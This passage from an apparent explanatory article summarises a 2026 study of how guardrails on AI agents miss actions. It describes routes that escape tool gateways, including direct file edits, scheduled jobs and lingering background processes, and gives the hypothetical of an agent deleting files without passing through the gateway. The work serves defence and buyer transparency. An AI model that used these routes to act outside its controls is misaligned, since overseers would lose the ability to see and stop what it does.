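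A control on actions can also miss the action. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls. The simplest gateway in front of an agent's tools fully covers only one route, calls to remote tool servers. Five routes escape every arrangement except monitoring in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. They include file changes that a coding agent's built-in tools make directly, scheduled jobs, and programs that keep running in the background after a command has finished. A company could therefore install a gateway to stop its agent from deleting files, and the agent could still delete them without using the gateway.

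These results come mostly from analysing the designs, because the experiments covered only four of the 15 routes. Toyoda and colleagues suggest that vendors publish which routes their products inspect. That would help buyers choose a product better than the word "guardrail" does.

Kernel monitoring can record almost every action, but not what the data contains. It could record that an agent opened a connection at two in the morning and sent a large file, but not whether its user was running a backup or stealing a customer list. Telling the difference still requires reading the text, and sometimes even that won't be enough.
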